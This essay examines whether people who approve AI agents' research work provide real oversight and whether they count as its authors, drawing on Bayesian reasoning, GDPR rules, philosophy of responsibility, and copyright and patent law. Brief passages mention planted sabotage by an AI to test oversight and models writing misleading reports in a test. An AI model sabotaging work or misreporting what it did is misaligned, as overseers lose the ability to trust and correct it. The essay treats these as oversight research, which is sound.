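Of 1,000 pieces of work, 100 are unsound. The first approver passes 95 of the unsound ones, while her colleague passes 30. The first approver's signature raises the probability that a piece of work is sound by only 0.3 percentage points. If she passed sound and unsound work at the same rate, her signature would provide no information.

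A high approval rate alone doesn't show that approval is only formal, because the work may simply be good. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude's requests for permission. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it adds that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If 99% of the commands are safe, a user who refuses every unsafe command, and 2% of the safe ones out of caution, approves about 97% of the total, the same rate as a user who approves 97% of requests at random without reading them.

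Users' behavior when nobody asks them for approval is more informative. In an earlier analysis of Claude Code, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%. According to CFA UK's summary of the same study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, experienced users also let Claude act without asking more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

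An interruption is better evidence of attention than an approval, because a person usually has to notice something before interrupting. But experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, on which it needs more correction. The roughly 91% of turns without an interruption are no more informative than a row of approvals. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's conclusion that requiring approval of every action creates friction without necessarily improving safety. The calculation supports this conclusion, because a hundred formal approvals are worth no more than one, although Anthropic sells the agent and has an interest in removing the friction.

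Measuring how often an approver passes unsound work requires knowing which work was unsound. Chan and colleagues propose that companies randomly sample AI output and record the kind of review each item received, its defects, how serious they were and when they were found. Suppose that a year later a company knows of 100 serious defects, 70 of which its reviewers caught before approving the work. Assuming one defect per item, the reviewers passed at least 30% of the defective items, and more if some defects are still undiscovered.

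This method is slow, and it suits code better than research, where experts can disagree about whether an analysis is defective. Companies may count both a quick glance and a detailed audit as review. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed work could also mislead, because people tend to review the riskiest work most closely.

Planting faults is faster. Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and counting how often a company's oversight catches it. A company could similarly test a human approver by planting a known fault in each of five reports. The nearly formal approver has a 77% chance of passing all five and the discerning one about 0.2%, so the test would usually distinguish them. It would work less well if the planted faults were easier to spot than real ones, or if approvers read more carefully because they expected a test.

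### What a real approval requires

An approver can make a real decision only if she understands the work and has time to examine it, the authority to refuse it, and a workable alternative to accepting it. If one of these is missing, the others may not help.

Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless". This is too strong if the only question is whether the approval is informative. An approver who understood nothing could reject everything that failed a good test, and her approval would score highly in the Bayesian calculation. But all of the information would come from the test, which the company could use without her. Her approval also wouldn't count as oversight under Chan and colleagues' definition, which requires understanding as well as control.

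Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of the measurements published by Anthropic or OpenAI covers whether people understand the work. The rate at which people intervene comes closest, but someone can tell an agent to try again because the output looks wrong, without understanding the code. One employee told Anthropic that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

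Bodkin and colleagues propose an oral examination. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for up to about ninety minutes, at short notice and without AI help in answering. Those questioned would have to explain the design, code and process in depth, and show that they had considered the results carefully. They wouldn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the field fully can. If the group failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work. No AI company has tried this, so it isn't clear how well auditors could tell real understanding from quick preparation.

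Understanding can also fade in people who once had it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, the skills a reviewer needs. Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without enough checking. Mosier and colleagues (1996) found in an experiment that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of this bias. Naming a responsible approver may therefore help, even if that person only signs. But it can also create what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where someone takes the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control.

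The time an approver needs depends on the work. Ten minutes may be plenty for a one-line correction but is very little for 300 experiments. Approvals can also become merely formal without anyone intending it, if the number of requests rises and the working day stays the same length. The reviewers in He and colleagues' study each handled about twice as many changes as before.

To have real authority to refuse, an approver needs both a "reject" button and the freedom to use it without penalty. At the same company, the official target counted merged changes, so rejecting a colleague's change kept it out of the count. It isn't known whether reviewers there felt this pressure, but an approver who is penalized for each refusal will probably refuse less often. For this reason, Bodkin and colleagues want to forbid retaliation after their audits and keep the results out of performance reviews.

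The researcher in the example had a practical alternative, because she could keep the old training method and lose only the saving. An approver has much less choice if refusing would halt a project that hundreds of people are waiting for. The option of human review can also disappear. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee says that people there have "really no choice" but to have another copy of the model read the first one's output.

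European data-protection law distinguishes real from formal human involvement in decisions about individuals, such as whether someone gets a loan. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank could easily evade this by having an employee confirm whatever the computer produced, so the European data-protection authorities' guidelines, revised in 2018, require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the computer's result without actually influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

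This test covers authority, and its competence requirement covers much of understanding. It covers time only indirectly, since considering all the relevant data takes time, and it doesn't mention a practicable alternative. Its requirement of actual influence comes close to the definition of formal approval, but the guidelines set no error rate at which influence becomes too small. Someone whose approval is nearly formal still rejects some work, and a court might or might not consider that enough influence.

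The law doesn't cover the choice of a training method, because that isn't a decision about an individual, but one case decided under it closely resembles the example. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The court held that calculating the score could itself be the automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it, even though the lender formally decided whether to grant the loan. By the same reasoning, the agent made the real decision when it narrowed 40 changes down to one. This doesn't settle whether the agent is also an author of the work.

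### Managers who approve work they have not read

Managers also approve work they haven't read. A head of research may sign off on dozens of projects a year, trusting the people who did them, and hardly anyone objects. If this is acceptable when people do the work, it may seem unfair to demand more when AI agents do it.

Approving work without reading it can be sensible. A manager who trusts a good engineer is relying on the work being very likely sound before anyone checks it. If 99% of an agent's work is sound, a discerning approver raises this only to 99.7%, although she may spend as many hours as she would raising it from 90% to 96.7%. A company may even know an agent's record better than an employee's, because it can run the same agent on thousands of tasks with known answers. For cheap and reversible work, reading everything would often waste time.

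When a manager approves a change without reading it, somebody else usually understands it. The engineer who wrote it knows why it is there, a colleague has reviewed it, and the manager can ask either of them about it. When one agent has done the work and another has reviewed it, the manager may be the only person involved, so if she hasn't read it, no person has. Bodkin and colleagues' standard allows for this difference by requiring at least one of the people responsible, though not every approver, to understand each important part of the work. Under that standard, a manager could approve work unread in a team of engineers who know their code, but not in a team that only forwards agents' reports.

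Agents' mistakes are also less independent than those of a human team. Engineers with different training will make partly different mistakes, and one may notice another's. If the agents are copies of one model, they are more likely to make the same mistake, and a reviewer based on that model may miss it for the same reason.

An agent's record can also go out of date quickly, because companies replace their models every few months. People arrive at a figure of 99% by checking the agent's earlier work, either themselves or with tests they trust. If they stopped checking once it reached 99%, they might not notice when a new model brought it down to 90%.

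## A person with a tool, or an AI with an approver

A building inspector may check every beam in a house and have the power to stop the work, but the architect still designed it. In AI research too, a person can approve work without being its author. Even if the researcher in the training-cost example had spent a week checking the agent's work, that alone might not have made her the author.

### Four parts of authorship

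*Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) gives counterexamples to the simplest definition of an author, the person who wrote the text down. Copying out the Bible doesn't make anyone its author, and a scientific paper may have one author who supplies the ideas and another who writes them up. Traditions also differ in what they emphasise. According to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), English intellectual property law grew up alongside the Romantic idea of the author as sole originator, whose labour and originality produce the text. In journalism and science, authors must also take responsibility for what they publish.

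An author in the full sense does four things:

- originates the content, meaning the ideas, findings or story
- controls the form, such as the wording, the code or the layout
- endorses the work, by presenting it as something they stand behind
- answers for it, if anyone questions it or it turns out to be wrong

A novelist working alone does all four, so nobody needs to ask which matters most. Endorsing a work and answering for it are the easiest to confuse. A new head of department may have to correct a predecessor's report that she never endorsed, and a scientist may sincerely endorse a paper whose statistics she couldn't explain.

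In the training-cost example, the goal came from the researcher, but the agent originated nearly all the content and controlled the form of both the code and the report. It isn't clear how much of the result the researcher endorsed. She may have been vouching for the report's claims, or only agreeing to try the change.

She and her company must answer for the change, because nobody can fire or sue an agent. She also has a duty to explain the work, but if a colleague asked her why the change worked, she would probably have to ask the agent.

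### The argument that the researcher used a tool

Someone who sees a person with a tool can argue as follows:

1. The agent acts only when someone asks it to.
2. It has no aims of its own and no stake in the result.
3. Whoever uses a thing without aims is the author of what it makes.
4. The researcher used the agent, so she is the author.

It is no longer obvious that agents act only when asked, because they start other agents, and one request can lead to days of work that nobody specified. For now, every such chain begins with a person's request, but that does little to show that the agent is only a tool. A portrait painter who works only on commission also waits until someone asks, and is still the author of the portrait.

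Whether an agent has aims depends on what an aim is. In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) adopts a functionalist view, on which a mental state is whatever plays the right part in turning what a system perceives into what it does. On this view, AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, has the aim of winning because it tracks the board and makes moves that tend to win. By the same standard, the agent in the example had the aim of making training cheaper.

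The natural reply is that a person gave the agent this aim, and that the agent loses nothing if it fails. In *Authorship Without Writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) note that language models have no interests, so they can't benefit from credit or be harmed by blame. This supports the claim that the agent has no stake in the work better than the claim that it has no aims. But Köhler also offers a way to make the tool argument without claiming that the agent has no aims, since people use agents with aims as instruments all the time. A sheepdog wants things and makes decisions, but the shepherd still counts as the one who brought in the sheep.

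Köhler was writing about responsibility for harm, and it is less clear that authorship works the same way. If a pig digs up a truffle, the pig found it, even though the farmer owns it and is responsible for any damage to the neighbour's garden.

The premise that using something without aims makes a person the author of its output has a more serious problem. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier program from DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 with moves that surprised its makers. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, conclude that the makers weren't responsible, in any meaningful sense, for its specific successful moves. Yet if AlphaGo has no aims, the premise implies that someone at DeepMind was the author of moves nobody there had thought of.

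A defender could say that using a tool requires guiding it as well as switching it on. This seems right, but then calling the researcher the author requires knowing how much she guided the agent, and she gave it one sentence of instruction.

### The argument that the agent did the research

Someone who sees an AI with an approver starts from the content instead:

1. The author is whoever made the choices that fix the content.
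2. The agent made those choices.
3. Approval adds no content.
4. So the agent is the author.

One objection is that many processes determine content without being authors. Evolution determined the shape of a bird's wing, and the controller in Zoph and Le's 2016 experiment determined the layout of their best network. The reply is that a choice has reasons behind it, unlike the outcome of a blind search, and the agent gave reasons in its report for preferring one change to the other 39. But the reasons in a report may not be the real ones, as the models' misleading write-ups in Owen and Bye's test showed.

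The premise that the agent made the important choices holds for the training-cost example, even though the researcher decided what to work on and ruled out anything that lowered quality. Her request was compatible with all 40 changes and with many others that the agent never considered. Similarly, asking for a comedy about a wedding rules out most plays but doesn't write any part of one. The premise doesn't hold for every project in which an agent does the searching, because a goal can be so exact that it leaves little thinking to do. Some of the mathematicians who spent months refining AlphaEvolve's scoring rules may have come close to setting such a goal.

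The claim that approval adds no content is too strong as it stands, because selecting can be creative. A photographer who takes 64 pictures and throws away 63 has shaped what people see. Information theory measures such choices in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one of 40 equally promising changes takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. The nearly formal approver described earlier accepts 97.7% of the work she sees, so each of her decisions contributes on average at most

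−0.977 log₂ 0.977 − 0.023 log₂ 0.023 ≈ 0.16 bits

If she accepted only half, each decision could contribute a full bit, and ten decisions could select one version out of 1,024. An approver who keeps sending work back can therefore become something like an author. The researcher, however, made only one decision about one recommendation. Counting bits gives an idea of how little of the content can come from someone who nearly always says yes, though it doesn't measure a decision's importance, since one refusal can prevent a disaster.

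Another objection is that approval changes what the work is. Signing a contract makes it binding without altering a word, and the agent's change was only a suggestion until the researcher accepted it. This is a good reason to think that approval matters, but it doesn't show that approval adds content. Someone who thinks approval is what makes a person the author should therefore reject the idea that authorship is about determining the content.

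### Compilers, patrons and cases in between

People often support one description or the other by comparing the agent with something familiar. The table shows who does each part of an author's work in six such cases and in the training-cost example.

| Case | Originates the content | Controls the form | Endorses it | Answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program and compiler | Programmer | Programmer; compiler settles details | Programmer | Programmer |
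| Photograph | Photographer, from what was there | Photographer | Photographer | Photographer |
| Film | Writer, director and others | Director and crew | Director and studio | Director and studio |
| Ghostwritten speech | Speechwriter, within the politician's views | Speechwriter | Politician | Politician |
| Student's paper | Student, often with the professor | Student | Both | Both |
| Commissioned painting | Painter, within the patron's subject | Painter | Painter; patron accepts it | Painter |
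| Training-cost example | Agent, within the researcher's goal | Agent | Researcher | Researcher and company |

A compiler is a program that turns a programmer's code into instructions a chip can run. Under both arguments, the programmer is the author. The compiler has no aims, and its many small choices, such as where to store each number, don't affect what the program is supposed to do. People who see agents as the next step after programming languages have this case in mind. But two correct compilers should turn the same code into programs that do the same thing, while two agents given the researcher's one sentence could make entirely different changes to the training method.

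A camera records thousands of details that the photographer never thought about, but she chose the place, the moment and the frame, so on both arguments she is the author of the picture. The arguments lead to different conclusions about a camera that someone ties to a tree to photograph any animal that walks past. If it takes a remarkable picture of a lynx, the camera's owner is the author on the tool argument. On the other argument, hardly anyone chose what is in the picture, and the researcher's position is closer to this owner's than to the photographer's.

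The tool argument doesn't apply to a film director, because a director works with people who have their own aims. If the director is the film's author, it must be because he or she controls the whole film through repeated takes and months of editing. A researcher who corrects an agent twenty times in an afternoon has some of this control. The researcher in the example had about as much control as a producer who watches the finished film and agrees to release it.

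When a politician reads out a speech that an aide wrote, newspapers rightly attribute the promises in it to the politician, because a promise belongs to whoever makes it. Research findings are different, since whether a training method saves money doesn't depend on who endorses it. The comparison therefore fits the company's decision to adopt the change but fits the discovery poorly.

Hurshman and colleagues give the professor's case its most careful treatment. They imagine two professors, Smith and Jones. Smith gives a junior researcher called Charlie the basic idea for a paper, a rough structure and some references. Charlie writes a draft, Smith criticises it, Charlie revises it, and Smith checks the argument and the citations before adding her name. Jones does the same with a language model in place of Charlie. Smith counts as an author by the usual standards of medical research, although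 she wrote none of the text. Hurshman and colleagues conclude that Jones is also an author, since she contributed the same things.

They consider several ways the two cases might differ. Smith trains a young colleague and Jones doesn't, but that concerns the benefits of working with people rather than what either professor put into the paper. Jones can't trust her Charlie to avoid stupid mistakes, so she has to check more, which may make her more of an author than Smith. A text may also seem to need an author who means something by it, and a language model may seem to mean nothing. They suggest that Jones can supply the intention by accepting the text as an expression of what she wants to say.

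The argument is convincing for Jones, but the researcher in the example did much less. She supplied no idea for the solution and no structure, asked one question, and checked almost nothing. The closest human parallel is a professor who suggests a broad topic, skims the finished paper and adds her name. Hurshman and colleagues mention that most people consider it unethical to take authorship without making a meaningful intellectual contribution.

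The researcher also resembles a patron, who picks the subject, pays, and accepts or refuses the painting. Suppose two patrons send the same letter and the same fee, one to a painter and the other to a machine that has no aims but paints just as well. Nobody thinks the painter's patron painted the picture. But on the tool argument, the machine's patron is the author of her picture, because no one else is eligible. The principle that helps Jones counts against this, since the two patrons contributed exactly the same. It seems better to judge people by what they contributed than to give them authorship because it would otherwise go to nobody.

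### Joint authorship, or none

If neither the person nor the AI did all the work, perhaps both are authors. Earp (2025), in *Doing ethics with AI*, explores whether a language model could play a role like that of a "junior author". Two people can be joint authors without anyone knowing what percentage of the credit each deserves, so dividing the credit numerically is a separate problem, which Shapley shares address.

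Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017) gives some support for a joint view. Nyholm ranks kinds of agency by what a system can do. A very simple agent pursues a goal while responding to its surroundings, like a robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and drops them in a bucket. A more advanced agent also follows rules, and a supervised agent does so under an authority that can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can understand criticism and defend or change its actions. Nyholm regards self-driving cars as supervised agents, which act together with the people who start, supervise and manage them.

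A research agent is harder to classify. It can revise its work in response to criticism and defend the work in writing, which the cars of 2017 couldn't do, but people disagree about whether it understands the criticism. If it does, there is some reason to consider it more than a supervised agent.

Nyholm illustrates supervised agency with an adult and a child who rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult had the idea and supervises, so the adult is responsible. The case shows that someone can be responsible while doing very little, but it is less useful for deciding authorship. If the child had painted a mural at the adult's suggestion, few people would call the adult the painter.

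In 2020, Köhler denied that supervision makes the work joint. Going for a walk together is different from walking beside a stranger, and Köhler argued that AI systems lack the capacities needed to do things together in this sense. A current agent that keeps track of a researcher's plan and asks her about it is arguably closer to a walking companion, though it is unclear whether it shares her purpose or only behaves as if it did. Hurshman and colleagues suggest that only the behaviour matters for some purposes and that, judged by its behaviour, a language model has many features of a co-author.

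Human authors often can't answer for everything in their papers, though one who could answer for nothing would be unusual. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, observes that an expert in data analysis may barely understand the hypothesis of a paper that lists them as an author. Science could stop requiring authors to be answerable, in which case some AI systems may already qualify. It could apply the requirement strictly, but then many people would lose their authorship and some large studies would have no authors. Or it could ask authors to answer only for their own parts, which Levy considers the smallest change from present practice. This would still exclude AI, because it can't take responsibility even for its own part.

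The remaining possibility is that the change to the training method has no author. The researcher didn't originate it, and the agent may lack something an author needs, such as a stake in the work or the intention to communicate. Complicated things can exist without a designer, as a bird's wing does. The researcher can still be answerable for the change, just as she would be for adopting a method she found in an anonymous note.

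The drawback of saying "no author" is that it can suggest nothing in particular produced the work. The agent still found the change, and a better agent might have found a better one. Anyone who wants to know where progress comes from needs to know this, whether or not the agent counts as an author. Of the four answers, the tool argument fits the training-cost example least well, because the researcher contributed so little to the content. Which of the other three fits best depends mainly on whether authorship requires more than making the choices.

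### Small steps from user to approver

The example is near one end of a series of cases. Suppose a project involves 100 decisions, from picking the approach to naming the files. In version 0, the researcher makes all of them. The agent takes over one more in each later version, until in version 99 she decides only whether to approve the work.

She is clearly the author in version 0, and it seems that losing one decision in a hundred can't turn an author into a mere approver. Applying this 99 times leads to the conclusion that she is still the author in version 99. But one can also start from version 99, where she merely approves. Getting back one decision can't turn an approver into an author, so she merely approves even in version 0, where she makes every decision herself. Since the same reasoning leads to opposite conclusions, something must be wrong with it.

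Philosophers call this the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but removing nearly all of them does. Some philosophers think there is a sharp line that nobody can find, while others think that neither "heap" nor "not a heap" quite applies to some cases in the middle. On both views, small differences add up, so the ends of the series are clear even if nobody can say where one gives way to the other.

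Some decisions matter more than others, so the point at which authorship becomes unclear depends on what the researcher hands over first. She may still be the author after handing over 70 decisions if she starts with file names and formatting, but her authorship may be in doubt after five if she starts with the choice of approach. In the training-cost example, she kept the goal and the final approval, so someone who thinks the goal outweighs everything else may place the example nearer the middle. But a vague boundary is no reason to treat the two descriptions as equally good.

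Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes a real series of this kind, in which programmers gradually lost control over what they made. Programmers once wrote every statement a machine would carry out and could explain each one. With some later languages, they no longer determined the order of the steps. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers its makers can't read. A system that keeps learning after delivery also keeps changing, so nobody can test the final version. In genetic programming, a process modelled on evolution writes the program. An autonomous agent acts where its maker may not see it. Matthias says the programmer's role has changed from "coder" to "creator of software organisms".

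Each step in this history removed a different kind of control, and the parts of authorship may likewise move to AI at different times. Coding agents took over much of the form of the work before they contributed many of the ideas, and people have endorsed the work and answered for it throughout. A single line between "tool user" and "approver" would have to combine all of these changes.

The people involved may not notice when they go from using a tool to approving an AI's work. Studies cited in *Authorship Drift* (2026) found that people's claims to authorship of AI-assisted writing can differ from their measured contribution. A researcher's own sense of having done the work is therefore weak evidence. An organisation that needs a definite answer can set a cut-off, as countries do with the voting age, even if little changes at that exact point.

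### Blame for a result that nobody controlled

Matthias was mainly concerned with harm. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The maker couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. If nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed, there is a responsibility gap.

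One possible way to close the gap is to put a human approver in charge. Matthias, discussing a program that diagnoses lung cancer, objects that if an expert could check every machine, nobody would need the machines. His objection is too pessimistic for AI research, because checking a result can take much less time than finding it, although checking uses up some of the time the agent saves.

Nyholm replies that being unable to predict or control a machine doesn't by itself excuse the person who uses it. If someone switches on a dangerous device that she knows behaves randomly, that knowledge makes her responsible for the damage. The researcher likewise knew that agents make mistakes. Köhler also argues that there is no special gap in responsibility, because being responsible for such an AI system is like being responsible for an animal that someone uses as an instrument.

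People also consider supervision when they assign responsibility. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports an experiment in which participants considered the supervisor of a supervised AI system more responsible for its wrongful action than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. If employees think the same way, naming an approver will increase the blame she receives, even if she has no more control than before.

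She would then be in the moral crumple zone described earlier. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, though the moral version protects the automated system rather than the person. Nyholm describes two accidents from 2016 that show how much a company can influence who is blamed. After one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, Google accepted some of the responsibility. After a fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot, Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible".

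A responsibility gap leaves out someone who should take some of the blame, while a moral crumple zone blames a person more than they deserve. Avoiding both means asking what each person could have done. Suppose the new training method damages the next model. If an hour of checking would have revealed the fault, the researcher was careless to approve it after ten minutes. If only a month of work would have revealed it, the blame belongs with whoever decided that ten-minute approvals were enough for changes of this size. If nobody could reasonably have found it, there may be no one to blame, as with many accidents that don't involve AI.

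### Less credit, the same blame

Danaher and Nyholm describe an "achievement gap", the positive counterpart of a responsibility gap, in which something good happens but no person did enough for it to count as their achievement. They assess achievements by four things: the value of the result, the person's causal contribution, how much effort or dedication she put in, and whether she acted voluntarily. The causal contribution must not be mostly luck. Buying a ticket is necessary to win the lottery, for example, but it isn't much of an achievement.

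The researcher does well on value and voluntariness. Her request was as necessary to the result as the ticket was to the lottery win, and it took about as little effort. Her claim is stronger than the lottery winner's if it took skill to see that training costs were worth reducing, and weaker if all her colleagues already knew that. Danaher and Nyholm think supervising machines leaves more room for achievement than maintaining them or following their instructions. But the more a machine discovers on its own, the less of the result its supervisor can claim.

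*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to them, accepts that automation threatens people's achievements but argues that talk of "gaps" rests on conceptual ambiguities. The two supposed gaps differ in at least one important way. A victim of harm may be owed an explanation or compensation, so it matters if nobody can be held to account, but nobody is owed a person to credit when training becomes cheaper. Achievements can also shift to other work. The mathematicians who refined AlphaEvolve's goals may have achieved as much as they would have by solving an easier problem by hand.

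Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry*, point out that carelessness is enough to make someone blameworthy, whereas deserving credit takes some effort, talent or sacrifice. Using AI usually reduces the effort, which makes credit harder to earn without making carelessness more excusable. If the agent's change saves the company millions, the researcher deserves little praise for her ten minutes, but if it ruins a training run because of a fault she could easily have found, she deserves as much blame as if she had written the code herself.

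This can look unfair to her, but the same thing happens outside AI. Someone who forwards a colleague's report earns little credit if it's good, but can get into trouble if it's bad and they didn't read it. If the researcher spent two days repeating the most important experiment and questioning the agent about the changes it had rejected, she would deserve some credit for establishing that the new method worked and much less blame if it later failed, though she still wouldn't have discovered it.

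## How law and scientific publishing name an author

Copyright offices, patent offices and journals need a name for every work they register or publish, so they have to decide who counts as its author. Each has a test of authorship written for its own purpose, and the researcher in the training-cost example passes some of these tests and fails others.

The law also treats the parts of her project differently. Copyright can protect the wording of the agent's six-page report and the code it wrote, but American copyright doesn't extend to ideas, processes or methods. Patent law governs ownership of the new training method itself.

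### Copyright and the camera

American courts first faced a version of this problem with photography. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), a printing company that had copied a portrait of Oscar Wilde argued that photographs couldn't be copyrighted because a machine made them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, published in January 2025, recounts that the Supreme Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin" and then looked for what the photographer had originated. Napoleon Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and evoked the expression he wanted. Because those choices were visible in the picture, the Court considered him its author.

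Copyright in the US requires some creativity, though the amount can be tiny, and hard work can't replace it. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court rejected the theory that "sweat of the brow" earns copyright.

Disputes over commissioned work are closer to the case of an agent. A charity asked an artist for a sculpture, gave him detailed suggestions, and later claimed to be its author. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the artist, who had sketched the design and carried it out, was an author. An appeals court had already said that commissioning the work and giving detailed directions were not enough to make the charity a joint author, because it had contributed only ideas. In another case, a man told a printer exactly how to rescale and reletter a set of maps. He was the author, although the printer did all the physical work, because the printer's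 job was "rote or mechanical transcription".

So a person can have another party do all the labour and still be the author, as long as the person makes all the creative decisions. The agent was much more like the sculptor than the printer, and the researcher gave it less direction than the charity gave the sculptor.

### The Creativity Machine

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to establish that a machine can be an author. He applied to register the copyright in a picture, naming his program, the Creativity Machine, as its author and himself as its owner. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal.

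The Copyright Act doesn't define "author". In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Millett (2025) inferred from the rest of the Act that an author must be human. Authors own property from the moment they create a work. Their copyright lasts for their lifetime plus 70 years, some of their rights can pass to a widow or children, and transferring a copyright takes a signature. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. Wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as things people own, use and repair.

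None of these features is essential on its own. In the nineteenth century, copyright covered books by married women, although the law barred the women from owning it. Millett argued that the provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human.

Millett also considered what Congress understood when it passed the Act in 1976. As evidence, she used the 1978 conclusion of a commission Congress had set up to study the subject, which called a computer "an inert instrument" that does only what someone directs it to do. This poorly describes an agent that picks one change out of 40, but the ruling doesn't need the description to be true today. On this reasoning, becoming more capable brings an agent no closer to being an author unless Congress changes the law.

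Thaler pointed out that companies can be authors. Under the rule on works made for hire, an employer is "considered the author" of what its staff create. Millett answered that "considered" means a human's authorship passes to the employer, so if no human created the work, there is nothing to pass on. An AI company therefore owns the copyright in a report its researcher writes but may own none in a report its agent writes.

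The decision means that a machine can't be an author under American copyright law, but the courts still have to decide how much a person must do to be the author of what a machine produces. Thaler had insisted throughout his application that the machine worked alone. When he later argued that he was the author because he had built and used it, the court held that he had raised this too late. The Supreme Court then declined to hear the case, according to *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a note by the law firm Knobbe Martens.

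### Prompts and control

The Copyright Office concluded in the January 2025 report that, with the technology generally available at the time, prompts alone don't give a person enough control to be the author of an AI system's output. It also concluded that people keep the copyright in anything of theirs that remains perceptible in the output, such as a drawing they fed into the system, and in any creative editing or arranging they do afterwards. Using AI for brainstorming doesn't affect their claim to what they then write themselves.

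To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with a long list of instructions about light and focus. The picture matched some of the instructions but not others. Gemini also filled in everything the prompt left out, including the cat's breed and pose, and gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different cat.

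Some commenters proposed to the Copyright Office what it calls authorship by adoption, in which a person becomes the author of an output by deciding it is the one they want. One compared this to a painter who keeps adding paint until the canvas matches the picture in his head. The Office sided with critics such as Daniel Gervais, a law professor, who gave the example of someone who walks into a gallery wanting a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one, but doesn't become its painter by recognising it. Approving a finished work therefore doesn't make someone its author under copyright law, however carefully they examine it.

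The Office is less convincing about people who revise their prompts many times. It compares this to rerolling dice, which gives more outputs to choose from but no more control. But someone who changes the prompt after seeing a picture also changes which pictures are likely to come next. Through many such corrections, they can determine much of the result, just as an approver can by repeatedly sending work back. The Office itself says the issue is the degree of control. It accepts that a photograph from a stationary camera can have copyright even if an animal walks into the frame by chance, because the photographer chose the angle, location and exposure. The owner of the camera that photographed a lynx might qualify on this basis.

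*Allen v. Perlmutter* may show when the courts will treat a person who uses AI as an author. Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney, and it won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, he applied to the Copyright Office for registration that September without mentioning AI. The Office already knew about the picture from the publicity and asked him to exclude the parts Midjourney had generated. He refused, and the Office rejected his application.

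Allen sued in 2024. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he argues that he refined the picture through more than 600 prompts and that Midjourney is a creative technology like Sarony's camera. In January 2026 the government asked the court to rule for the Office without a trial (U.S. Copyright Office, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The case was still pending in late May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). In July, Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described Allen as still asking the court to overturn the refusal.

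The court would have to look at what the 600 prompts changed, because their number alone can't settle the case. They may be evidence of effort, which *Feist* makes irrelevant, or of 600 creative decisions, which might be enough for copyright. A court in China has already accepted a similar argument. It found that a man who made a picture with generative AI could stop someone else from using it, partly because his prompts had determined certain details.

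The researcher in the training-cost example would have a much weaker claim than Allen, because the agent chose every word of the report and every line of code. In the Copyright Office's view, neither the report nor the code has an author, so copyright doesn't cover them. If she had rewritten the summary, she could have claimed copyright in her version.

### Who conceived the invention

Patent law uses a different test, because patents protect what an invention does, not how someone describes it. American courts call conception "the touchstone of inventorship". The US Patent and Trademark Office restates the test in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). An inventor must have formed in the mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The idea must be a particular solution, "not just a general goal or research plan", and clear enough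 that someone with ordinary skill in the field could build the invention without extensive research or experiment.

This rules out much of what the researcher did. Making training cheaper without reducing quality is a general goal, and nobody could have carried out the winning change from her request alone.

She may have understood the change by the time she approved it, since the report explained it. But learning of a solution is not the same as conceiving it, and a manager doesn't become the inventor of an employee's device by reading the plans. Under the USPTO's guidance on plants, someone who notices that a new plant is unusual and propagates it can't patent it unless they also contributed to its creation. If the same principle applies to a training method, a researcher who only recognises a good result and uses it hasn't invented the method.

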